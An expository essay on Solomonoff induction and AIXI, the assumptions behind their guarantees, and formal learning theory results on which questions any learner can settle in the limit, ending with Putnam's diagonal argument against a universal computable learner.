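# What idealized optimal agents assume about the world and when those assumptions fail

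## How a universal-induction agent predicts and acts

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue when the predictor does not know what produces it. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. The method averages the predictions of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. It gives hypotheses with shorter programs more weight at the start, then shifts weight towards those that have predicted the data well. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 on, extends the method to choosing actions. An AIXI agent uses it to predict the results of each course of action and follows the one with the highest expected reward.

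No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, so they serve as ideals. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares Solomonoff induction to exhaustive search in chess, a known optimum that practical programs only approximate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI", the theory around AIXI, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. Both ideals owe this standing to a few theorems that rest on assumptions about the world. Their value depends on what those assumptions are and what happens when one of them is false.

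### Predicting a binary sequence

A learner receives a stream of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Before each symbol arrives, the learner assigns a probability to 0 and a probability to 1. This setting also covers classification and regression problems, which Rathmanner and Hutter show how to recast as continuing a sequence.

A hypothesis about the stream is a measure $\mu$, which assigns to every finite string $x$ the probability that the stream begins with $x$. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of $x$ must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, $\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1)$. The fair coin gives every string of $n$ symbols the probability $2^{-n}$. A deterministic law such as "always 1" is also a measure that puts all its probability on a single stream. Given that the stream begins with $x$, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is $\mu(1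 \mid x) = \mu(x1)/\mu(x)$. A measure is computable if some program can calculate its values to any accuracy.

The learner does not know which measure is the true one. So it gives each hypothesis $\nu$ on its list a positive weight $w_\nu$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and predicts with the weighted average, or mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x).$$

The learner updates the weights with Bayes' rule. After it sees $x$, the posterior weight of hypothesis $\nu$ is $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$, which is the prior weight $w_\nu$ multiplied by the probability of the data under $\nu$, then divided by $\xi(x)$ so that the weights sum to 1.

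For example, suppose an agent gives weight 1/4 to the hypothesis "always 1", 1/64 to "five 1s, then 0s forever", and 1/2 to a fair coin. The remaining 15/64 can go to hypotheses that begin with a 0, which the first 1 rules out. The stream begins 11111.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of 11111 | Product | Posterior | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 16/64 | 0.89 | 1 |
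| Five 1s, then 0s | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 0.056 | 1/2 |

The mixture therefore gives the next 1 a probability of 0.89 + 0.056 × ½, or about 0.92. The coin started with the largest weight but lost its lead because it gave the first five symbols a probability of only 1/32. "Always 1" and "five 1s, then 0s" fit those symbols equally well, so the odds between them are still 16 to 1. The learner's confidence that the 1s will continue rather than stop exactly here therefore comes from the starting weights. The sixth symbol will separate the two hypotheses. If it is a 0, the weight of "always 1" drops to zero for good, and "five 1s, then 0s" has twice the coin's weight.

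### Which hypotheses, and with what weights

In the example somebody picked the hypotheses and the weights by hand. Solomonoff's idea was to let programs supply both.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer: a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to do next. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls any input to such a machine a program. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other one, provided that its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate. There are infinitely many universal machines, as there are many programming languages, and the theory has to fix one of them, the reference machine $U$, before it can measure anything. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print the string and halt:

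$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string can look patternless and still have low complexity. Bédard's example is the first ten billion decimal digits of π. A code based on digit frequencies needs more than 30 billion bits to transmit them, but a program of a few lines can generate them by summing a well-known series.

To convert complexity into weight, we require that no valid program be the beginning of another. If we choose each bit of a program by flipping a coin, a given program $p$ comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. Because no program begins another, these outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it lets us use $2^{-|p|}$ as a weight. We number all the hypotheses and give hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of its number. A hypothesis that takes ten bits to specify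 gets a weight of 1/1024. Under this rule, the weights in the example correspond to descriptions of two bits, six bits and one bit.

The natural choice for the list is all computable measures, but no program can list exactly those. Some machines print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another, and no general procedure can identify these machines. Levin's solution was to include them. For example, a machine might read one random bit and print 1s forever if the bit is 0, but print a single 1 and then nothing more if the bit is 1. Its output always begins with 1, but it begins with 11 only half the time and never with 10, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to only one half. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows this kind of shortfall, so that $\nu(x) \ge \nu(x0) + \nu(x1)$. The semimeasures that arise from machines fed with random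 bits are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. A program can approximate these ever more closely from below, but its output doesn't show how close the current approximation is.

A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and every computable measure is among them. The weighted average over this list is the universal mixture:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x).$$

Solomonoff induction is prediction with this $\xi$. It can also be defined by feeding the reference machine coin flips and taking $M(x)$ to be the probability that its output begins with $x$. Each program $p$ that prints $x$, possibly followed by more, contributes $2^{-|p|}$ to this probability. $M$ and $\xi$ agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports the stronger result that the two constructions yield the same class of predictors when taken over all universal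 machines and all computable weightings. In that sense, choosing a reference machine is equivalent to choosing the weights.

### What the mixture guarantees

Nearly everything that is provable about the mixture follows from a single inequality. The mixture is a sum of terms none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x \text{ and every hypothesis } \nu.$$

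The mixture dominates each hypothesis on the list, which means it gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them.

To turn dominance into a statement about performance, let a predictor that gave probability $p$ to the symbol that arrived pay a log loss of $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, an even guess costs one bit, and a symbol that the predictor had ruled out costs infinitely much. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole string, so their logarithms add, and the total loss of a predictor on $x$ is simply minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to $x$. The regret of the mixture against hypothesis $\nu$, meaning its total loss minus that of $\nu$, is therefore

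$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \nu(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\nu(x)} \le -\log_2 w_\nu.$$

A hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, however long the stream is. In the example, the mixture gave 11111 a probability of 18/64, a loss of about 1.83 bits, while "always 1" had no loss. The mixture's regret was therefore about 1.83 bits, which is within the limit of $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits.

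The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from, so the bound holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses or one that follows no law. But the bound only limits how much worse the mixture predicts than the best hypothesis on the list. If every hypothesis on the list predicts badly, the mixture may predict badly too, even though its regret is small.

For an absolute promise, that the predictions become correct, the data have to come from something on the list. This is the assumption of realizability, and for the universal mixture it means that some computable measure $\mu$ generates the stream. The convergence theorem then states that, with probability 1 under $\mu$, the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol approach the true ones:

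$$\xi(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_t) - \mu(x_{t+1} \mid x_1 \dots x_t) \to 0.$$

Its proof averages the regret bound over the streams that $\mu$ generates. At each step, the expected regret, measured with natural logarithms, is at least the squared distance between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones. The total regret stays below a constant, so the squared distances also have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero. Rathmanner and Hutter's version of the theorem bounds the expected sum of squared errors over all time by $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extends the convergence from the next symbol to any statement about the infinite future. These results don't require the stream to consist of independent draws or have stable frequencies.

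Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states the guarantee as a bound on mistakes. If a program $p$ generates the stream, a predictor that always bets on the symbol to which $M$ assigns the higher probability makes at most about $1.4\,|p|$ errors in total, so a 1,000-bit program allows about 1,400 errors in an infinite sequence. The bound is enormous for a complicated world, although many of the errors can come early. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a stream that repeats one picture with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound on total error is of the order of a million, but after one copy of the picture the bound on the remaining error is tiny, because the predictor only has to learn that the picture repeats.

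The predictor also approaches certainty slowly and unevenly. After $n$ 1s in a row, the universal mixture gives a 0 a probability of about $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This is because "five 1s, then 0s" belongs to a family of hypotheses, one for each $n$, and those with simpler values of $n$ have more weight. Solomonoff induction therefore gives a higher probability to a break after 1,000,000 repetitions than after 982,093. Both probabilities are very small, and the bound on the total limits how often such increases can occur. But Leike notes that the probability of a 0 falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, so no one can compute in advance a schedule for how certain the predictor will be.

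### From prediction to action

At each step $t$, an agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. Together, the environment and policy determine the probability of each possible future, and therefore the expected reward.

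An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite value, so Leike multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$, chosen so that the discounts add up to a finite number. The commonest choice is geometric, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for a constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight of the whole future; with $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 steps. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the sum $\Gamma_t$ of the remaining discounts so that it too lies between 0 and 1:

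$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\text{history}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, \text{history}\Big].$$

If the true environment $\mu$ were known, the best agent would be easy to define: it follows the policy with the highest value in $\mu$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this agent AIμ and regards it as nothing more than standard decision theory. (His version adds up plain rewards over a finite lifetime where Leike discounts.) AIXI results from one substitution. Where AIμ uses the true environment, AIXI uses the universal mixture $\xi$, now an average over all lower semicomputable environments with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$:

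$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\xi}.$$

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected value under the universal mixture. Each candidate policy specifies an action after every possible history, so it can include trying something and continuing only if the results are good enough. AIXI therefore needs no separate instruction to explore, because it experiments whenever the reward it expects to gain from what it would learn exceeds the reward it expects to lose by experimenting.

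Sometimes an agent expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain from what it learns. Suppose it has two buttons, A and B, and considers two environments. A always gives a reward of 0.6 in both. B always gives 0 in the first environment, which has weight 0.9, and 1 in the second, which has weight 0.1. Pressing A forever has a value of 0.6. Trying B once and then keeping to the better button has an expected value of $0.1(1-\gamma) + 0.64\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 0.63, so the agent tries B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 0.586, so the agent presses A. Since A gives the same reward in both environments, pressing it doesn't change their weights, and the agent repeats the same calculation and presses A at every step. If the second environment is the true one, the agent loses 0.4 of reward each time and never observes anything that would reveal the loss.

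This case is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the agent predicts the results of pressing A perfectly. But a passive predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. The guarantee for agents is therefore weaker, and Leike calls it on-policy value convergence. If the true environment is in the mixture, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows approaches that policy's true value. Its estimates for actions it never tries need not improve at all. AIXI can therefore predict the results of its own actions correctly and still choose the wrong actions, and with badly chosen weights the loss can be drastic.

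The definitions also treat the agent and its environment as two separate rules. The agent's rule produces actions, the environment's rule produces observations and rewards, and nothing the environment does can change the rule by which the agent chooses. Leike considers this separation accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but it is often false for an agent in the physical world, because the agent's computations are themselves events in its environment.

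Hutter presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters whose only assumption about the environment is that a computable distribution generates it. The definitions and proofs above require somewhat more than this assumption.

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| The world follows a computable law | The convergence theorem and on-policy value convergence, which need the true $\mu$ to be in the mixture. The regret bound does without it. |
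| The law is fixed | The same two theorems: one $\mu$ governs the whole stream, so any change over time has to be part of $\mu$ and adds to $K(\mu)$. |
| Simpler laws are likelier | The definition of the universal mixture, through the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. They set the constants in the bounds; convergence itself needs only positive weights. |
| One reference machine defines "simple" | The definition of $K$, and through it every weight, every constant and every choice that AIXI makes. |
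| The agent stands outside its environment | The definitions of environment and policy as separate rules, and hence the definitions of value and of AIXI. |

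## Which questions any learner can settle in the limit

A learner may end up with a false belief because of its assumptions, or because no learner could have answered the question from the same data. Formal learning theory, a field between logic, philosophy and computer science, can distinguish these cases. Researchers take a question and a set of worlds that the learner considers possible, then try to prove either that some method of inference reaches the right answer in all of those worlds or that no method does.

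The idea of judging methods by whether they converge to the truth goes back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, according to *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024). The mathematics dates from the 1960s. In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's rules of inductive inference, arguing that other rules would detect general patterns more reliably. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, then described a machine that answers yes or no and may change its mind any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is correct. E. Mark Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal and applied it to language learning in 1967. Kevin Kelly built a general theory of scientific inquiry on it in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

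The halting problem is a simple case of Putnam's idea. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. But a machine can run a given program, answer "no" while it is running, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once, and the last answer is right. If the program runs forever, "no" is right from the start, although nobody watching the machine can rule out a later "yes". In Putnam's words, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". A problem that a program can solve in this way is called limit-computable.

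### Learners and questions

Learning theorists apply the same standard to questions about the world. The learner still receives a data stream one symbol at a time, but now it has to answer a question about the whole stream instead of predicting the next symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* treats a hypothesis as the set of data streams on which it is true, rather than as a probability measure. The learner's background assumptions are also a set, $K$, of all the streams it considers possible. A question is a collection of hypotheses, its possible answers, exactly one of which is true on each stream in $K$. A learner is a function $L$ that gives an answer after every finite sequence of symbols. It solves the question in the limit if, for every stream in $K$, there is a time after which $L$ always gives the true answer.

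This definition does not require $L$ to be computable. An ideal learner may complete infinitely many calculation steps between symbols, so if no ideal learner can settle a question, no real learner can either. The learner only observes, and its answers do not affect the data.

### Ravens and emeralds

Suppose an ornithologist examines ravens one by one to find out whether all of them are black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) compares two learners. A cautious learner never goes beyond the evidence. It answers "not all" once it sees a raven of another colour and gives no answer before that, so if all the ravens are black it never answers. A bold learner answers "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and switches to "not all" as soon as it sees an exception. It ends up with the right answer whether or not an exception turns up, so it solves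 the question in the limit.

On this argument, the sceptic is right that the next raven could always be white, however many black ones came before, so the bold learner never gets a guarantee that all ravens are black. But if all ravens are black, a learner that waits for that guarantee will never state the truth.

The bold method works because "all observed ravens are black" is refutable, meaning that if it is false, finitely many observations will contradict it. Its negation is verifiable, meaning that if it is true, finitely many observations will establish it. Both properties depend on $K$, because a hypothesis becomes easier to refute or verify when fewer streams are possible. This refutability is stricter than Karl Popper's requirement that some possible observation conflict with a scientific theory. For example, "the first raven is black and some later one is not" meets Popper's requirement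 because it conflicts with a white first raven. But it is not refutable in the stricter sense, because if all ravens are black, it is false and no observation ever contradicts it.

Nelson Goodman asked what entitles anyone to expect future emeralds to be green. An emerald is grue($t$) if it is green and someone examines it before time $t$, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Each $t$ gives a different hypothesis, so there are infinitely many to consider instead of two. For example, "all emeralds are grue(6)" predicts five green emeralds followed by blue ones forever. Choosing between this and "all emeralds are green" is like choosing between "five 1s, then 0s" and "always 1", but without starting weights to settle the matter.

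Suppose the possible worlds are the one in which all emeralds are green and, for each $t$, the one in which all are grue($t$). A learner that answers "green" until a blue emerald appears, and then names the one grue hypothesis that fits, eventually settles on the right answer in every one of these worlds. A learner that always expects the next emerald to be blue never gives the right answer if all emeralds are green.

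This argument does not assume that grue hypotheses are unnatural or improbable. It also does not depend on vocabulary, only on which data streams are possible and which of them each hypothesis contains. Solvability therefore differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the reference machine. The favoured answer does depend on $K$, the set of possible worlds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some other sets the same analysis favours answering "grue" after a run of green emeralds.

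Even with Goodman's original possibilities, the requirement to be right in the end leaves a learner much freedom. Every hypothesis in the puzzle is refutable, and *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) describes a simple procedure for such cases. The learner numbers the hypotheses in any order and always conjectures the first one that the data have not contradicted. If "green" is tenth on the list, the learner may work through nine grue hypotheses first, but it still ends up right. To favour green from the start, a learner needs some further aim, such as changing its mind as seldom as possible.

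### Rules with exceptions

Conjecture and refutation can fail when the hypotheses allow exceptions. Suppose an observer knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations contradicts either hypothesis. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group may turn out to be the exceptions. An observer who starts with "white" and waits for a contradiction will therefore keep that answer forever, even if every later swan is black.

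The question is still solvable. One method from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to begin with either answer and switch when more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour. For example, suppose the observer starts with "black", the first 50 swans are black and all the others are white. The observer switches after the 117th white swan, when the share of white reaches 117/167, just over 70%. From then on the white share only grows. If there are finitely many exceptions, their share of the total shrinks towards zero, so the answer is eventually right and stays right. Any other fixed majority would work as well as 70%.

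A similar method works for some questions about frequencies. Schulte and Juhl consider a coin whose long-run frequency of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Every finite run of tosses is compatible with both values, yet a learner that always guesses the value closer to the frequency observed so far will eventually settle on the right one.

### The characterization theorem

Neither swan hypothesis is refutable, but each is made up of refutable parts. "All but finitely many swans are white" is true exactly when at most 0 swans are black, or at most 1, or at most 2, and so on. Each of these claims is refutable. For example, a fourth black swan would refute "at most 3 swans are black". The hypothesis is therefore a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, which means a list of them joined by "or", possibly endless, that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

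Kelly's book proves the characterization theorem for questions with countably many answers. Some learner solves such a question in the limit if and only if each answer is a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses.

This structure is sufficient because the learner can put the refutable parts of all the answers into one numbered list and always give the answer containing the first part that the data have not contradicted. The true answer has at least one true part. Let $R$ be the first true part on the list. Only finitely many parts come before $R$, all of them false, and the data contradict each one after some finite time. After that, $R$ is always the first part left, since the data never contradict it, and the learner gives the true answer for ever.

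For the other direction, suppose some learner $L$ solves the question. For each answer $A$ and each time $n$, define the hypothesis

$$R_{A,n} = \{\varepsilon \in K : L(\varepsilon_1 \dots \varepsilon_m) = A \ \text{ for all } m \ge n\},$$

which contains every possible stream $\varepsilon$ on which the learner answers $A$ from time $n$ on. This hypothesis is refutable. If it is false, the learner gives some other answer at a time $m \ge n$, and the first $m$ symbols are enough to show it. And since $L$ settles on the right answer on every stream in $K$, the answer $A$ is true exactly when $R_{A,n}$ is true for some $n$. So $A$ is the disjunction of $R_{A,1}$, $R_{A,2}$ and so on.

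*On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) proves a more general version in which the observations may arrive in any order. In this version, each part is the conjunction of a verifiable and a refutable hypothesis, because a part may become refutable only after some initial evidence arrives.

### A question that no learner can settle

If every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is possible, we can ask whether 1 occurs infinitely often. This is the swan question without its background assumption. If 1 stands for a black swan, "finitely many 1s" means that all but finitely many swans are white, but the alternative now includes sequences in which both colours keep appearing forever. Schulte and Juhl give an example from physics, in which physicists report each year whether they have found a new elementary particle, and the question is whether there are only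 finitely many kinds to find.

No learner can settle this question in the limit. The proof uses an adversary who knows how the learner works and chooses the data in stages.

1. The adversary sends 1s until the learner answers "infinitely many". If this never happens, the stream contains infinitely many 1s and the learner never gives the right answer.
2. The adversary then sends 0s until the learner answers "finitely many". If this never happens, the stream contains finitely many 1s and the learner has settled on the wrong answer.
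3. The adversary goes back to sending 1s, at least one of them, and repeats the two stages for ever.

If some stage never ends, the learner fails for the reason given there. If every stage ends, the stream contains infinitely many 1s, but the learner keeps returning to "finitely many" and never settles. The argument assumes only that the learner answers after every finite sequence.

One learner follows a sensible-looking rule. It answers "finitely many" when the unbroken run of 0s at the end of the data makes up at least half of the data so far, and "infinitely many" otherwise. It eventually settles on the right answer if the 1s stop, or if they recur regularly, say at least once in every hundred symbols. The adversary proceeds against this learner as follows.

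| The adversary sends | Total symbols | Run of 0s at the end | The learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | infinitely many |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | finitely many |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | infinitely many |
| three 0s | 6 | 3 | finitely many |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | infinitely many |
| seven 0s | 14 | 7 | finitely many |

The 1s arrive at positions 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and the learner changes its mind twice for each 1. The same construction would defeat a more elaborate rule, though the resulting stream would be more complicated. Alexander (2010) points out in *On guessing whether a sequence has a certain property* that applying the construction to a naive guesser yields concrete sequences, three of which are in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

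Alexander also proves that if every finite sequence has one continuation with a certain property and another without it, then no one can settle in the limit whether an arbitrary sequence has that property. In the swan problem, too, every finite record can continue either way, and an adversary could alternate between white and black swans as the observer's answers change. But doing this for ever would produce infinitely many swans of both colours. The background assumption excludes such a stream from $K$, so the observer still succeeds.

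One objection is that nature is not an adversary, so the streams that defeat a learner might be too improbable to matter. In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, the philosopher Suppes (1998) called Kelly's proposal to replace probability with computability as the central concept of scientific method "an extravagant thesis". Probability does change the result here. If a fair coin produces the stream, then with probability 1 the stream contains infinitely many 1s, and a learner that always gives that answer is right. But assuming a fair coin is a far stronger assumption about the world than assuming that the data consist of 0s and 1s. The adversary argument shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not which one to make.

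Hypotheses about probabilities also need a different standard of success, because no finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The usual one requires the chance of giving the right answer to approach 1 as the data grow. In 2017, Konstantin Genin and Kelly proved a theorem characterizing which hypotheses can meet this standard.

### What the computability assumption buys

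Suppose the learner assumes that some program prints the data stream. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so there are countably many programs and therefore countably many possible streams. The hypothesis that the data stream is $\sigma$ is refutable, because if it is false, the data will differ from $\sigma$ at some position. Each answer to a question about the stream is then a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, one for each computable stream on which the answer is true. By the characterization theorem, an ideal learner can settle every question about the stream, including whether 1 occurs infinitely often.

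As in the proof, the learner numbers all computable streams, finds the first that agrees with the data so far, and gives the answer that is true of that stream. If the actual stream is number 1,000 on the list, at most 999 wrong streams come before it, and each disagrees with the data somewhere. Once the data has ruled them all out, the learner has identified the actual stream and therefore has the correct answer to every question about it.

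The adversary can still produce a stream on which this learner fails. That stream must be uncomputable, because the learner succeeds on all the computable ones. A program that generated it would have to compute the learner's answers, which is impossible because no program can determine which programs print forever. When a program can run the learner, as with the one in the table, the adversary's stream is computable too, so the question stays unsolvable for computable learners.

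The computability assumption helps an ideal learner by leaving only countably many possibilities. Baltag and colleagues show that a learner can identify the state of the world in the limit only if there are at most countably many possible states. This is because the learner must give each correct answer after some finite sequence of data, and there are only countably many such sequences. The weaker assumption that the stream is limit-computable also leaves countably many possibilities, and an ideal learner that assumes only this can still settle every question about the stream in the limit.

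Settling a single question may require much weaker assumptions. The half-of-the-data rule solves the question about 1s if the learner assumes that the 1s either stop or recur at least once in every hundred symbols. Uncountably many streams satisfy that assumption, and most of them are uncomputable. A short program can carry out the rule.

A Bayesian learner can also use the computability assumption. Suppose it gives every computable stream a positive weight. Finitely many streams carry all but a tiny fraction of the total weight, and the data eventually rule out every wrong one among them. The weight on wrong streams therefore shrinks towards zero, and the posterior probability of the actual stream approaches 1. Schulte and Juhl report Juhl's more general result that if any learner can settle in the limit whether a hypothesis about a binary stream is true, then some prior lets a Bayesian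 learner do so.

### When the learner's assumptions are to blame

The adversary produces a different stream for each learner. On any single stream, some learner is right about whether there are infinitely many 1s, because one learner could always answer "infinitely many" and another always "finitely many", without looking at the data. So the claim that no learner could have succeeded is always about a set of possible worlds, and it means that each learner fails in at least one of them.

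This gives a way to test whether a particular agent's failure was avoidable, given the set of worlds in which it is supposed to do well. If the question is unsolvable over that set, any other agent would also fail in at least one of those worlds, so the failure counts as unavoidable. If the question is solvable over the set and the agent still fails in one of the worlds, its assumptions or method are at fault.

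Suppose a learner considers only the green and grue hypotheses, and the emeralds are green ten times, then blue ten times, then green for ever. The twenty-first emerald contradicts the learner's last remaining hypothesis, leaving it with nothing to conjecture. The learner fails because its assumptions are too narrow. One that also allowed for a second change of colour would have succeeded, since this adds only countably many refutable hypotheses.

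The same is true of the ideal learner that assumes computability, when it meets the uncomputable stream its adversary built. Someone could add that stream to the top of the learner's list, and the new learner would succeed on it and on every computable stream. But the adversary would then build another stream on which the new learner fails. Adding streams to the list can repair any countable set of these failures, but no list can repair them all.

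Some neuropsychologists, for example, picture the mind as a network of separate modules and try to infer its layout from the abilities that patients lose after brain damage. In 1994 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that no amount of stimulus-and-response evidence can distinguish between some of the possible layouts, so no method can be sure of finding the true one. In the same year Jeffrey Bub showed that a reliable method exists under certain restrictive assumptions about how the modules connect. Both arguments considered the same kind of evidence, but Bub's assumptions left fewer possible layouts.

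### What success in the limit leaves out

A learner that solves a question in the limit may take any length of time to do so. If there is a non-black raven, it need not appear to the bold ornithologist by any particular date. When one does appear, the ornithologist knows that the new answer is final, but if all ravens are black, the ornithologist never gets confirmation that the answer is right. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

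Gold's 1967 paper also defined two stricter standards, according to the encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit*. In finite identification, the learner must announce when it has the right answer, and in fixed-time identification, it must have the answer by a deadline set in advance. If all binary streams are possible, any yes-or-no question whose answer the data always reveal with certainty also has such a deadline. Schulte and Juhl explain this with a tree of all the finite sequences that leave the question open, which branches at each new symbol. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an endless branch, a stream on which the question stays open forever. No such stream exists, so the tree is finite, and its longest branch sets the deadline. The raven question does have an endless branch, the stream of only black ravens, so no learner can meet the stricter standards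 for it.

Success in the limit also places no restriction on what a learner believes at any particular time. A learner that answers "not all ravens are black" for the first million black ravens, and only then adopts the bold method, still settles the question in the limit. The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this objection to convergence as an aim, and learning theorists have responded by adding other aims to it. The universal mixture's guarantees are stronger than convergence alone because they limit its total error, but they don't give a time by which it will have made its last mistake either.

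Gold's definition was a popular model of learning until Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning in the 1980s (Shafer 2021, *Language Identification in the Limit*). For many problems, Valiant's model gives a definite number of examples after which a learner is likely to have a nearly correct rule. But the learner has to assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which neither Gold's model nor Solomonoff induction requires.

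## The computability assumption and why no computable agent can fully use it

When a program generates the data stream, an ideal learner can settle every question about it by searching a numbered list of all computable streams. No program can produce such a list, so there are patterns a computable learner will never detect, even in a world that follows a computable law.

No program can list all the computable streams and nothing else. Suppose one could. Then another program could use the list to compute a stream whose first symbol is the opposite of the first symbol of stream 1, whose second symbol is the opposite of the second symbol of stream 2, and so on. This stream is computable, so it would have to be on the list, perhaps as number 50. But it differs from stream 50 at the fiftieth symbol. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) give the same proof for functions on the whole numbers in *Learning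 Recursive Functions*. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the reversed symbols lie on the diagonal of a table with one stream in each row.

### Putnam's two demands

Carnap hoped to define a degree of confirmation, a number that would express how strongly any body of evidence supports a prediction. Putnam objected in 1963 that a correct definition would amount to a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and that no such machine can exist. In the reconstruction by Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, the proof concerns two demands on a predictor:

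1. It must detect every computable pattern. If the stream follows one, the probability that the predictor gives to the next symbol must approach 1. (Putnam asked only that it rise above 1/2 and stay there.)
2. It must be computable, because otherwise nobody could follow it as a method.

Putnam based the first demand on what scientists can discover with existing methods. They could discover, for example, that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, so he argued that any faithful reconstruction of those methods must make that discovery possible too. Carnap rejected the demand, answering that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to allow only laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it.

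To prove that the demands conflict, take any computable predictor $p$ and build a stream against it. At each step, run $p$ on the stream so far and add the symbol that $p$ considers no likelier than the other:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p(0 \mid x_1 \dots x_t) \le 1/2,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program that contains $p$ can carry out this rule, so the stream is computable. Yet $p$ never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first demand. (If a program can calculate $p$ only approximately, it can do so to within 0.1. The next symbol then never gets more than 0.6, which still does not approach 1.)

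A simple example is Laplace's rule of succession, which assigns probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ to the next symbol being a 1 after $n$ symbols, $k$ of which were 1s.

| Stream so far | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Symbol added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result, 010101…, is a simple alternating stream. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every symbol, so it does no better than guessing, while a predictor that uses the alternating pattern loses nothing. We could repair the rule by mixing in the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, but the repaired rule is still computable, so the same construction produces a new and more complicated stream on which it fails.

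Putnam thought this defect was peculiar to Carnap's approach. He argued that scientists can wait for people to propose hypotheses and always accept the earliest proposal that the data have not contradicted. This method leads to any true computable hypothesis that somebody eventually proposes. But the guarantee depends on what is proposed, and no program can generate proposals that include every computable hypothesis. In 1994 Kelly, Juhl and Glymour asked why Carnap's methods should not have the same outside help. Sterkenburg points out that a Bayesian can use it too, by giving a positive weight to each hypothesis on whatever list it receives. Putnam's argument therefore applies to every method of prediction.

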